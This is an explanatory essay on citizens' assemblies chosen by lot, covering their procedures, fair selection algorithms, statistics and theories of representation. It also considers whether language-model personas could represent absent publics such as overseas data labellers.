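# Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot in AI governance, and whether language models can stand in for absent publics

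## How a citizens' assembly works and what a simulated stakeholder is

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people picked by lottery to resemble a wider public. They study and discuss a political question over several days and adopt joint recommendations. Political theorists use the term "sortition" for filling public roles by lottery. The first modern assembly met in British Columbia, Canada, in 2004 to design a new electoral system, and an Irish assembly of 2016–2018 led to a referendum on abortion. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies worldwide, of which only about 25 are permanent institutions.

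Some advocates want citizens' assemblies to help govern artificial intelligence. DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes choosing decision-makers by lot, argues that AI affects everyone and that companies, experts and politicians should not settle the political questions about it alone. But a lottery draws from the residents of one city or country, and many of the people AI affects live elsewhere. One possible remedy is a simulated stakeholder, which is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) instructed to voice the views or interests of an affected group in the decision process.

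### From the question to the reply

An assembly starts with a commissioner, usually a public authority such as a ministry or city council, that wants advice on a problem. According to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, part of a manual for organisers, the commissioner should put the problem as a neutral question in plain language and publicly promise to respond to the assembly's recommendations. It should then have a separate organisation run the process, so that officials who may favour one answer do not control it.

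The organisers hold two lotteries. In the first, they send between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to people drawn at random from a list, such as a population register or a file of postal addresses. Anyone missing from this list, called the sampling frame, has no chance of a seat, which is why DemocracyNext warns against using voter rolls on their own. In the second, they draw from the people who volunteer to fill quotas for gender, age, place of residence and some marker of social position, such as education. This stratified selection produces a group of perhaps 30 people for a town, or 100 to 185 for a country, whose make-up broadly matches the census.

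The postal draw is meant to be fair, so everyone on the list has the same chance of an invitation unless the organisers deliberately send more letters to some areas. The quota draw then aims to make the final group resemble the public. Young people, rural residents and poorer people accept invitations less often, so volunteers from these groups need a higher chance of being selected than other volunteers. How well this corrects the imbalance depends on response rates and the selection algorithm.

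Members are paid for their time and spend the first sessions learning. Organisers prepare an information kit of 50 to 200 pages. Experts, campaigners and people with first-hand experience speak and take questions, and members can ask for more speakers if they think a view is missing. Most of the discussion happens in small groups with trained facilitators, who try to stop a few confident members from dominating. The groups draft recommendations, compare them in full session and revise them several times.

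Members also have the final say over the wording. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets a threshold of 75–80% support for including a recommendation in the final report. However, Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a survey of 289 cases for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that assemblies most commonly decide by majority vote, often with a minority report for the views that lost. The members hand their report to the commissioner, who publishes it and replies.

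The process is slow and can be expensive. Many national assemblies sit for 15 to 25 days, and budgets run from about $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France. An assembly may also advise rather than decide. In Ireland, the assembly sent its recommendations on abortion to parliament, and the government then called a referendum in which voters made the decision.

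### Polls, parliaments and panels

An opinion poll also questions a sample of the public, but it records what each person thinks that day, based on whatever they already know. An assembly is supposed to produce what Chwalisz, who led the OECD's work on citizen participation before founding DemocracyNext, describes as one collective and considered view, in contrast to the many individual views that other forms of participation produce.

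A deliberative poll lies between the two. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988. Its basic design, as Fishkin (2007) explains in *Deliberative polling*, is to survey a random sample before and after its members deliberate. Participants question experts and talk in moderated groups, much as in an assembly, but they adopt no joint text. The result is the change in their answers. Deliberative polls are larger and much shorter than assemblies. In Česnulaitytė's data they averaged 226 people and 1.6 days, against 90 people and 18.8 days for assemblies. The 18.8-day average comes from only six assemblies, because Česnulaitytė counted shorter processes as citizens' juries. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* also calls juries, panels and councils "citizens' assemblies". The umbrella term for all these bodies, including deliberative polls, is mini-public, which means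 any group selected at least partly by lot to deliberate on a public question.

A mini-public's format does not determine how much power it has. Česnulaitytė considers deliberative polls poorly suited to giving citizens influence over decisions, but one in South Korea had more influence than most assemblies. In 2017 the government gave 471 people three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They favoured resuming, and the government followed their choice.

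Members of an elected chamber owe their seats to voters and usually to a party. British Columbia tried a citizens' assembly in 2004 because politicians with party loyalties had an obvious stake in how the province elected them. Assembly members have no voters to please and no seat to defend at the next election. The drawback is that voters cannot remove them.

The organisers of a stakeholder panel invite groups with an interest in the matter (unions, employers, patients' associations), and each group sends somebody to speak for it. Members of a citizens' assembly do not speak for a group, and stakeholders appear there as witnesses. DemocracyNext advises against filling seats by direct invitation, even with people from groups that rarely answer invitation letters, because those members could feel that they were there solely to represent their group. It prefers sending more letters to the areas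 where such people live.

DemocracyNext suggests that organisers may assign some members to represent future generations or the natural world, as an exercise in thinking from another perspective. These members play a part on behalf of beings who cannot attend, as a machine does when it simulates a stakeholder.

### Language models and personas

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training runs the program on an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal settings to improve its predictions. *The persona selection model*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, likens the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". To predict a novel or an online quarrel well, the program has to predict what each character would say next, so it becomes able to write in the manner of many kinds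 of people. Further training then refines one character in particular, the helpful assistant that users meet. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this theory in full in *The Persona Selection Model*, but Anthropic is unsure how much of the behaviour of AI systems it explains.

In research on simulated publics, a persona is a description of a person or group given to a model so that it answers in that character. Without a persona, the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* is *p*(*y* | *x*). With a persona *d*, it becomes *p*(*y* | *x*, *d*). The persona makes some answers more likely and others less likely without retraining the model, so everything the model can draw on about such a person comes from the description or from its earlier training.

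*Justice After Identity* (Neuman 2026) gives the example of a model prompted to be a poor woman. The model does not become poor or female, and nobody can evict it. It may reproduce the vocabulary and opinions that its training text associates with poor women. Neuman treats it as an empirical question whether the model also reproduces the way living as a poor woman shapes judgement.

The instructions can be very simple. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discourse, used a basic prompt that told the model it was taking part in a citizens' assembly, named the topic and asked it to deliberate with the others. A longer version added that it should be respectful, give reasons and aim at the common good. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated something closer to a meeting, with six personas, three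 on each side of a policy question. In each of three rounds, every persona received the full transcript so far and added one contribution.

A persona replaces only part of what the model would otherwise do. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared the character's action at every decision with what the model produced without the persona. For three in four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. When the two differed, the model's default was more cautious. The figures may not carry over from fictional characters to workers or refugees, but there is still reason to question how much of what a simulated stakeholder says comes from the description and how much from the model, particularly if the real group is angry.

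Assemblies also use AI without personas. In Esch-sur-Alzette, a city in Luxembourg, facilitators put a smartphone in the middle of each small group, and software transcribed and analysed the conversation across several languages. The facilitators treated its output as a first draft and looked for what was missing. Many students at the local university commuted from outside the city and so could not be drawn in the lottery. Student facilitators held three recorded conversations with them and analysed the recordings on an AI-supported platform. MacDonald-Nelson and colleagues report that the results became part of the assembly's evidence and that some of the students came to speak in person.

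Software that translates, summarises or interviews can misrepresent people, sometimes badly, but they can check the record and object to it. When a model answers *as* a commuting student, no student has spoken, so there are no original words to check the answer against.

### What an assembly may claim

People who call an assembly legitimate may mean that people accept its claim on them, or that the claim is justified, whatever people think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls the first concept descriptive and the second normative. The descriptive concept, also called perceived legitimacy, is the one the sociologist Max Weber used. Some positions fall in between. David Beetham, for example, holds that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it in terms of the beliefs of those under it, which requires more than those people believing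 it is legitimate.

Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy. In a 2021 survey that DemocracyNext cites, between 55% and 71% of respondents in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy thought that governments should have to implement assemblies' recommendations. That support doesn't show that an assembly has a right to bind anyone, since a majority might also support a coup.

The more power an assembly claims over a decision, the more justification it needs. It may claim only to be heard, so that the authority must consider its recommendations but can then do as it likes. It may claim to be followed unless the authority gives reasons, so that a minister who rejects a proposal must publicly explain why. Or it may claim that its recommendations are binding. DemocracyNext asks commissioners to commit to responding to recommendations or acting on them, which is roughly the second claim.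 The Korean reactor poll, which had a mandate to decide, came close to the third.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, whereas advice only adds to them. A teacher who sets homework, for example, expects her instruction to settle whether the students should do it. On Raz's account, a body normally has this authority if the people under it would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. John Locke instead required consent, holding that nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it. An assembly could conceivably pass Raz's test, because its members have spent weeks on a question that most people have not studied, and still fail Locke's.

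### The data labellers' seat

Suppose a government convenes an assembly on AI at work and asks what rules employers should follow. The organisers draw the invitations from the national population register. Data labellers, who tag images, transcribe speech and rate models' answers to train AI systems, have a good deal at stake. But if most of the labellers who work for the country's firms live abroad and are not on the register, they cannot be invited. They are an absent public, meaning people affected by a decision who have no member in the body that deliberates on it.

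The organisers notice that the labellers are absent and offer a language model in their place. It plays a woman who works for a contractor overseas and earns a fixed sum per task. Members question it. One of its answers is that a proposed rule on checking AI systems for errors would mean more work for labellers at the same pay, and the members rewrite the rule. This raises the question of whether the labellers have been represented.

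Neuman thinks a government that owes a community a consultation still owes it after putting the questions to a model, and calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". But Neuman also thinks that simulations could help policymakers anticipate objections if researchers validate them against real people. Jang and colleagues likewise see more promise in using simulated deliberation to find arguments than in using it to simulate a real public. The point about pay may well be correct, and the members might have missed it. But the organisers could have done what their counterparts in Esch did and recorded a few conversations with actual labellers.

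What authority the assembly may claim over the labellers, and whether the model affects it, depends on where an assembly gets its legitimacy. The first of five possible sources is an equal chance of selection, which residents had but the labellers did not. The second is likeness to the public: the members resemble the country's population, while the persona at best resembles a labeller. The third is deliberation among those present. The case for the model is strongest here, since the members heard an argument and changed their minds.

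Authorisation is the act or rule by which people give someone the standing to speak or decide for them. Even residents' authorisation is in some doubt, because they never voted for the assembly's members, although their elected government set it up. No labeller has agreed to be represented. The last source is accountability, which means that the people represented can demand reasons from those who speak for them and correct, sanction or remove them. Residents who dislike the new rules can at least vote against the government that adopted them. The labellers have no vote in that country, and they may never learn that a persona spoke in their name.

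## Random selection and how closely an assembly resembles the public

If everyone accepted the invitation, organisers could fill an assembly with a plain lottery. This would be fair to individuals, because drawing *k* members from a population of *N* gives everyone the same chance of a seat, *k*/*N*. It would also tend to produce an assembly that resembles the public. If 30% of adults are graduates, for example, graduates would get 30% of the seats on average. Political theorists have emphasised the equal chance in particular. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) quotes one of them, Engelstad, who called it the "strongest normative argument in favour of sortition".

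In practice most people decline the invitation, and those who accept are not typical, so organisers can't both give every volunteer an equal chance and match the census. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 600 of them are graduates, in a country where only 30% of adults are. If every volunteer had a 10% chance, graduates would fill about 60 seats. If the organisers held graduates to 30 seats to match the census, each graduate's chance would fall to 5% and everyone else's would rise to 17.5%.

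Whether this is unfair to graduates depends on whether you compare everyone invited or only those who volunteer. In this example, graduates accept invitations 3.5 times as often as other people, but a volunteer without a degree is 3.5 times as likely to be picked as one with a degree. The average graduate and the average non-graduate who receive an invitation therefore have the same chance of getting a seat. But a graduate who was certain to accept still has a lower chance than a non-graduate who was equally certain.

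### The two draws for Climate Assembly UK

Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to advise on how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. In November 2019 Parliament sent letters to 30,000 addresses from the Royal Mail's file. According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, organisers drew 80% of the addresses from the whole file and 20% from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Anyone aged 16 or over at these addresses could volunteer, apart from politicians and some of their staff, but people without an address could not receive a letter.

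The organisers counted 1,748 positive replies, equal to 5.8% of the letters, which is normal for the UK. The rate per person is lower because each household had about two eligible people. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives a per-person rate of 2.9%, using a dataset with 1,727 volunteers.

A computer then chose 110 people, at most one per household, to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural residence and concern about climate change. The match was close for most of these traits. Of the 108 members who turned up, 36.1% had few or no qualifications, compared with 36.3% of the population, even though such people rarely volunteered.

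Concern about climate change was harder to match. About 5% of the public had told a pollster that they were "not at all concerned", equivalent to about six seats. Only four volunteers gave that answer, and three of them got seats. According to Climate Assembly UK's recruitment page, the organisers filled the remaining places with people who were "not very concerned". Together the two groups held 19 of the 110 seats, about three more than their share.

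### Choosing the fairest lottery

Many sets of 110 volunteers could have met the quotas, so the organisers needed a way to choose among them. The Sortition Foundation, which ran this lottery and many others, used to rely on a greedy method that researchers call LEGACY. It added people one at a time, choosing at random from those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

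Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues proposed LEXIMIN, an algorithm for selecting panels. In principle, it starts with a list of every panel that satisfies the quotas and assigns each panel *P* a probability λ(*P*). A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of λ(*P*) over all the panels that include them. LEXIMIN sets the probabilities so that the smallest individual chance is as large as possible. If several solutions tie, it maximizes the second-smallest chance, then the third-smallest, and so on. It then draws one panel using those probabilities.

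For example, suppose an assembly has two seats, and its quotas require one woman and one man, and one young person and one old person. Six people volunteer: two young women (Anna and Beth), two old men (Carl and Dev), an old woman (Edith) and a young man (Femi). Either young woman can sit with either old man, which makes four valid pairs. Edith can sit only with Femi, so there are five valid pairs in total. If the organisers drew one of these pairs at random, Edith and Femi would each have a 20% chance of being chosen and the other four people 40%. LEXIMIN raises the probability of Edith and Femi's pair to one third, which gives all six volunteers the same chance.

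A real pool allows far too many panels to list, but a small set of them is always enough to reach the fairest possible individual chances. The algorithm starts with a few valid panels and finds the best probabilities for them. It then finds the panel that would improve the result most, adds it and recalculates. It repeats these steps until no further panel would help.

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on ten real lotteries from six organisations. They kept the lotteries anonymous, but one has the same numbers of volunteers, seats and quota categories as Climate Assembly UK and is almost certainly that lottery. In that lottery, the average volunteer had a 6.4% chance of a seat. Under LEGACY, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance, and LEXIMIN raised that minimum to 2.6%. In the median lottery, LEGACY gave 46% of the volunteers a lower chance than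 LEXIMIN gave to anyone. The one lottery where LEXIMIN made little difference had very loose quotas.

The volunteers LEGACY almost never picked had several traits that were too common in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues calculate that, unlike the graduates above, these people can't make up for their lower chance of selection by volunteering more often. In the median lottery, the volunteer least likely to be picked had less than a hundredth of the average chance, so people like that would have to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person. This is impossible with average response rates between 2% and 5%, because their response rate would have to exceed 100%.

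LEXIMIN equalises the chance of selection among volunteers, but some people are more likely to volunteer than others. In 2020, Flanigan and colleagues proposed a method for equalising chances across the whole public. If person *i* accepts an invitation with probability *q*ᵢ, picking volunteers in proportion to 1/*q*ᵢ offsets these differences, so everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of reaching the panel. In a simulated population modelled on the UK, the greedy method gave some people less than half of an equal share and others 1.3 times an equal share, while the 1/*q*ᵢ method brought everyone close to an equal share.

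This method aims to treat all citizens alike, as a lottery is supposed to, and not only the keen ones. But it requires an estimate of *q*ᵢ, the probability that a person will agree to take part if invited. Organisers have no data on the people who ignored the letter, so the researchers inferred *q*ᵢ by comparing the volunteers with a general survey of the population. Their method also guarantees only looser quotas than organisers usually set. LEXIMIN needs no such estimates, and by June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used it for more than 40 panels.

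### Hidden traits, false answers and dropouts

A weakness of LEXIMIN is that it can end up choosing among only a few of the panels that the quotas allow. With the six volunteers, it can give everyone a chance of one third by using just three pairs: Anna with Carl, Beth with Dev, and Edith with Femi. Anna and Dev could then never serve together, although no quota forbids it. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) show that this matters for traits without a quota. Using data from 86 real lotteries, they removed one quota category at a time, such as age, and checked how often the resulting panel still met the removed quotas. For many of the categories, none of the panels LEXIMIN could draw met them.

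Their alternative, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same probability. It did better on the missing quotas and produced panels with a wider mix of traits, but it was less fair to individuals. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a 3.4% chance on average across 47 lotteries, against 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A second version is meant to keep LEXIMIN's individual chances while spreading the draw over as many panels as possible. With the six volunteers, it would give Edith and Femi's pair a probability of one third and each of the other four pairs one sixth. It produced almost all of MaxEntropy's extra variety, but it finished within the time limits on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

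Volunteers also report their own traits, and some may lie. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, so someone who claims a rare enough combination of traits can be certain of a seat. In Climate Assembly UK, the obvious lie would have been to claim no concern at all about climate change, because that group had more seats than volunteers. Attitudes, unlike age or education, cannot be checked against documents such as a passport or diploma.

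Limiting only the highest chances doesn't work either, since it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, called Goldilocks, minimises

max(π)/avg(π) + γ · avg(π)/min(π),

where π stands for the volunteers' chances and γ sets how much weight the lowest chance gets. In their data it came close to the best achievable minimum and the best achievable maximum at once. The best achievable maximum may still be very high, though. Under each of the four methods that de Azevedo and Gölz compared, more than half of the lotteries had at least one volunteer who was practically certain of a seat. When a quota needs every available person of some type, no formula can create more of them.

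The organisers of an assembly in Michigan used a simpler safeguard against a rigged draw. They turned LEXIMIN's probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and picked one by drawing its three digits live with lottery machines. Any volunteer could work out their own chance of being selected by counting the panels that included them.

Some members still fail to turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Quotas had done the most to bring in some of these same groups. Organisers usually keep alternates in reserve, and Assos and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks them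 by estimating who is likely to leave. It generally restored the quotas better than the usual rules of thumb. The estimates are unreliable, though. In two of the three American assemblies, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did best on the actual dropouts.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) instead chooses an initial panel that should still meet the quotas after people leave, even if the dropout estimates are somewhat wrong. Unlike the earlier method, it also keeps each volunteer's chance of selection between a minimum and a maximum. Narrowing that range makes the final panel miss its quotas by more, so equal chances and resemblance to the public conflict at this stage too.

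### Small groups and close votes

Even with no refusals or dropouts, a small assembly would miss many groups by chance. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, each randomly drawn seat goes to someone outside the group with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that the group gets none of the *n* seats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability.

| Group's share of the population | 40 seats | 100 seats | 300 seats |
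|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

A group that makes up 1% of the UK population has well over half a million people, yet a random assembly of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time. Another 37% of the time it would include exactly one, and the other members would have only that person to judge the group by. For people outside the sampling frame, such as the overseas data labellers, *p* is zero, so none would be chosen however many seats there were. A worldwide lottery would make them eligible, but most groups would then be a smaller share of the population being sampled.

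Organisers can use a quota to reserve a seat for a group if they know its size and can find a volunteer, but they can't do this for every group. Climate Assembly UK had 110 seats, while its seven selection traits, which included age, education and concern about the climate, allow 8,640 combinations. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that the number of quotas needed to cover every combination can grow exponentially, and that no panel can satisfy them all. Quotas for women and for young people therefore don't guarantee the right number of young women.

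Chance also affects an assembly's votes. Suppose the public would split evenly on a proposal after hearing the same evidence as the assembly. In a random sample of *n* people, the share in favour would fall within 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) of one half 95% of the time. This margin is about 15 percentage points for 40 people and 10 points for 100. A 57 to 43 vote in an assembly of 100 is therefore very weak evidence of which side the whole public would take. Quotas reduce this error much only if opinions on the proposal closely follow the quota traits.

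A high threshold for adopting recommendations makes it much less likely that one passes only because of who was drawn. DemocracyNext suggests 75%, or 30 members out of 40. If the public were evenly divided, a random draw of 40 people would include at least 30 in favour only about once in a thousand times. But this calculation assumes that members decide independently. In an assembly they spend weeks persuading each other, and one forceful speaker can move several votes at once.

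### The people who say no

Adding seats reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for differences in who volunteers. Suppose half the public trusts the government, and 4% of those people accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Two thirds of the volunteers will then trust the government. The expected share in the assembly will also be two thirds, whether it has 40 seats or 4,000, and quotas for age, sex and region won't change that unless trust varies with those traits. The organisers are unlikely to notice the skew unless they ask volunteers about trust.

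The climate question gives an idea of how large such a gap can be. Around 5% of the public was not at all concerned about climate change, but only about 0.2% of the volunteers were. A plain draw of 110 from that pool would have included, on average, a quarter of one such person. The organisers caught the problem only because they had asked. (Some volunteers may also have been less willing to admit their indifference to the organisers of a climate assembly than to a pollster.)

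Sending more letters would help with a gap like this if organisers know about it. Flanigan and colleagues simulated 1,000 pools of the same kind, and 754 had too few unconcerned people to fill the six seats. They could give everyone a nearly equal chance of selection once they accounted for this attitude, but they simulated 600,000 recipients, ten times the real number. Even then, the few unconcerned people who give up several weekends to discuss the climate may be quite different from those who throw the letter away.

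How many people accept an invitation depends a lot on what organisers ask of them. Lever's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* cites rates from 4% for the more demanding assemblies to 30% in a couple of exceptional cases, with an average of 15% across all types. Among those invited to Climate Assembly UK, education had the strongest estimated effect on volunteering. Older people, city-dwellers and men also volunteered at higher rates. So did people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that not every disadvantaged group stays away.

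Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, interviewed 34 people who had declined invitations to three Belgian mini-publics, where about 3% of those invited had accepted. He identified six kinds of reason for declining, including preferring to concentrate on private life and believing they were not the right sort of person to take part. Thirty-four interviews can't show how common each reason is. But quotas for age or education don't distinguish confident people from those who feel unqualified, and confidence could well affect what people say in a discussion.

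Quotas still make an assembly much more like the public in the traits they cover. The Lisbon Citizens' Assembly did not use stratified selection, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that its members had more formal education than the public and more often held white-collar jobs, much like elected politicians. The *Evaluation of CAUK*, an assessment of Climate Assembly UK, found that the usual participants (older, more educated, white and male) did not dominate that assembly, and that members' views on climate change were broadly representative before it began. An impact case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, recommends setting quotas for attitudes to the topic as well as for demographics. This seems right, even though people can misreport their attitudes more easily than anything else they are asked about.

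DemocracyNext defines an assembly's members as "broadly representative of a community". That description fits Climate Assembly UK in that its 108 members closely matched the population on six listed traits and roughly matched it on a seventh, and a lottery chose them from the 3% or so who were willing to come. This doesn't guarantee that every group of half a million people had a member in the assembly, or that a narrow vote there shows how the country would have voted after six weekends of study.

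## Why it matters who is in the room

Quotas can make an assembly's members similar to the public, but a person can resemble a group without doing anything for it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin raised this objection in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and much of the later work on the subject starts from her book. The main reply is that resemblance improves discussion in certain circumstances, but that helps only if discussion leads to better decisions.

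### Resembling people and acting for them

Pitkin defines representing people as making them present again where they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four senses of representation she distinguished. Formal representation covers authorisation and accountability. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them. Descriptive representation is the extent to which a representative resembles the people represented in appearance, interests or experience, and its only standard is the accuracy of the likeness. Substantive representation concerns what the representative does, which Pitkin describes as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

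An assembly could match the census perfectly and still fail by that last standard. Pitkin also complained that the descriptive view leaves no room for accountability. Farmers can hold a legislator to account for her vote on milk prices, but not for being a farmer herself.

The political scientist Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire's women legislators in the 1970s, when the state had a higher percentage of women in its legislature than any other. Most of them did not think of themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted little competition, so many of the women who took it were older homemakers who did not want a political career.

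Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, cites this case and accepts that representatives should above all serve people's interests. But she argues that shared experience can help them do so, mainly by improving deliberation. A right-handed legislator who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handed people, for example, has enough reason to vote in their interests. But when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments, a left-handed member is more likely to notice its flaws. Members of a citizens' assembly don't stand for re-election, so a group with nobody in the assembly can't threaten to vote them out either.

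### Mansbridge's four conditions and AI

Mansbridge thinks that having representatives who resemble the people they represent is worth the drawbacks under four conditions, and that the need for it varies with the group and the issue. One condition is distrust. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh was arguably the senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. He suggested wording modelled on the existing guarantee of equal rights regardless of race. The amendment's campaigners, who distrusted him and had reportedly heard his young aide call them "hysterical", rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge believes they might have accepted it from a woman senator, and that the states would then very probably have ratified the amendment.

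This is a guess about a single case, and the survey evidence she cites is mixed. Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if that person was Black, but women were no more likely to contact a woman. In AI governance, distrust seems most likely where one side controls the other's income. A data labeller whose contractor can stop sending her tasks might admit to another labeller that she rushes the difficult images, but tell a ministry's consultant that everything is fine. Organisers would need to check each group for this kind of distrust.

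Likeness also matters where interests are what Mansbridge calls "uncrystallized", meaning that the issue is new, candidates have taken no position on it and parties have not organised around it. Voters then can't choose a representative by her promises, so their best guide to how she will react is whether her life has been like theirs. In 1993 the US Senate considered an amendment to renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag. Others may have disliked the flag as much as Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, but she was the one who objected, and she persuaded enough senators to change their votes to defeat the amendment.

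Much of AI policy fits this description. Hardly any voters have chosen a legislator based on the legislator's views about how often labellers should recheck an image. Other AI questions have become more settled. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the vast majority of US states have introduced bills on AI. Employers and tenants can read a bill on decision-making algorithms and work out whether they support it.

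When people's interests are still unformed, it is hard to know which traits an assembly most needs to share with the public. In an assembly on AI at work, having software set your shifts may matter more than your age or sex. An assembly could match the census on every trait the organisers chose and still include nobody with that experience. Organisers could ask volunteers about it, as Climate Assembly UK asked about concern for the climate.

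Mansbridge's third condition is that people have regarded a group as unfit to rule, usually because the law once denied it the vote. If few women or Black people sit in a legislature, others may go on thinking that these groups can't govern. AI adds little to this argument, because although engineers may doubt that ordinary people can judge their work, the law did not single out ordinary people as a group. Still, an assembly on AI with hardly any women could reinforce a belief that technology is for men.

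Finally, members of a historically excluded group may accept decisions more readily when they see people like themselves among those deciding. This gain in perceived legitimacy could be large for some AI questions. Suppose an employer trains a hiring program on the records of a firm that rarely hired Black applicants. Black job-seekers would have good reason to doubt an assembly that had no Black members and approved such programs. But the presence of Black members could reassure only those job-seekers who had heard of the assembly.

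The case for likeness on AI is therefore strongest where interests are new and unformed, and elsewhere it depends on the group. It also supports including more than one member per group, even though a single person could in theory supply the missing perspective. Mansbridge argues that people from a disadvantaged group develop ideas together and may need company before they voice an unpopular view. They also need to be present wherever the detailed work happens. If an assembly of 100 splits into tables of eight, a lone labeller sits at one table, and members at the other 11 or 12 tables hear from her only in full session. She also can't show the others that labellers disagree, for instance about whether they would rather be paid per task or by the hour.

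### Giving reasons and answering questions

The argument for deliberation starts with the members' different experiences, because together they know more than any one of them does. Members have to give reasons for what they want, and the others can assess and question those reasons. This exposes mistakes and gives people a chance to change their minds. The final recommendations have then had scrutiny that the members' first opinions did not, so they deserve more weight than a count of those opinions.

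*Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2013) gives an example from New Haven, Connecticut, where residents were trying to stop muggings on a bridge. The police parked a car nearby, but the muggers waited until it left. Somebody suggested lights. A technician explained that a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lighting complicated, and another person asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant objected to the cost, at least $5,000 each, until someone proposed using federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

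The muggings might have stopped for other reasons, but the discussion produced an option that the police had not considered. It went unusually smoothly because everyone wanted the same thing. People discussing whether to let employers monitor staff with AI may disagree about what a good outcome would be, and no technician can settle that. Deliberation can also go wrong because all the members share a false assumption, or because they are tired and give way to a confident speaker.

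### Whether diverse groups reason better

Mansbridge thinks a random sample of Americans could govern about as capably as a New England town meeting, but she would keep such bodies advisory because lawmaking takes skills that a lottery doesn't select for. Landemore replies that differences in how members think can matter more to a group than each member's ability. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who study problem-solving.

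In their model, a function *V* gives every solution *x* a score. A problem solver is a rule φ that either keeps the current solution or moves to another that scores at least as high, so *V*(φ(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*). Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve the result. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with four solutions and three solvers.

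| Starting solution | Score | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 scores 0.75 on average over the four starting points, and each of the others scores about 0.69. Yet a team made up of Solver 1 and any number of its copies gets stuck at b when it starts from a. Solvers 1 and 2 together get from a to b to c to d. Solver 2 helps despite its lower average because it can move on from b, where Solver 1 is stuck. Solver 3 scores as well as Solver 2 but adds nothing to Solver 1, since it also gets stuck at b.

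The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a randomly drawn group will outperform a group of the best individual solvers. In Landemore's summary, the problem must be hard, the solvers must all be reasonably able, and at least one of them must be able to improve on any solution except the best. The group must also have more than a handful of members and be drawn from a large pool. She concludes that larger and more inclusive groups tend to be smarter, other things being equal. Since a whole country can't deliberate together, she recommends choosing members by lottery, which reproduces the public's range of thinking better than elections do.

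Landemore considers whether organisers should give extra seats to people who think in unusual ways. She rejects this because nobody can predict what problems a legislature will face over several years. She makes an exception for cases where the topic and the relevant minority are both known, such as a 2001 Australian deliberative poll on the position of Aboriginal people, in which the organisers deliberately over-represented them. The organisers of an assembly on AI also know its subject in advance. By the same reasoning, an assembly on AI at work could reserve seats for people whose work AI has changed.

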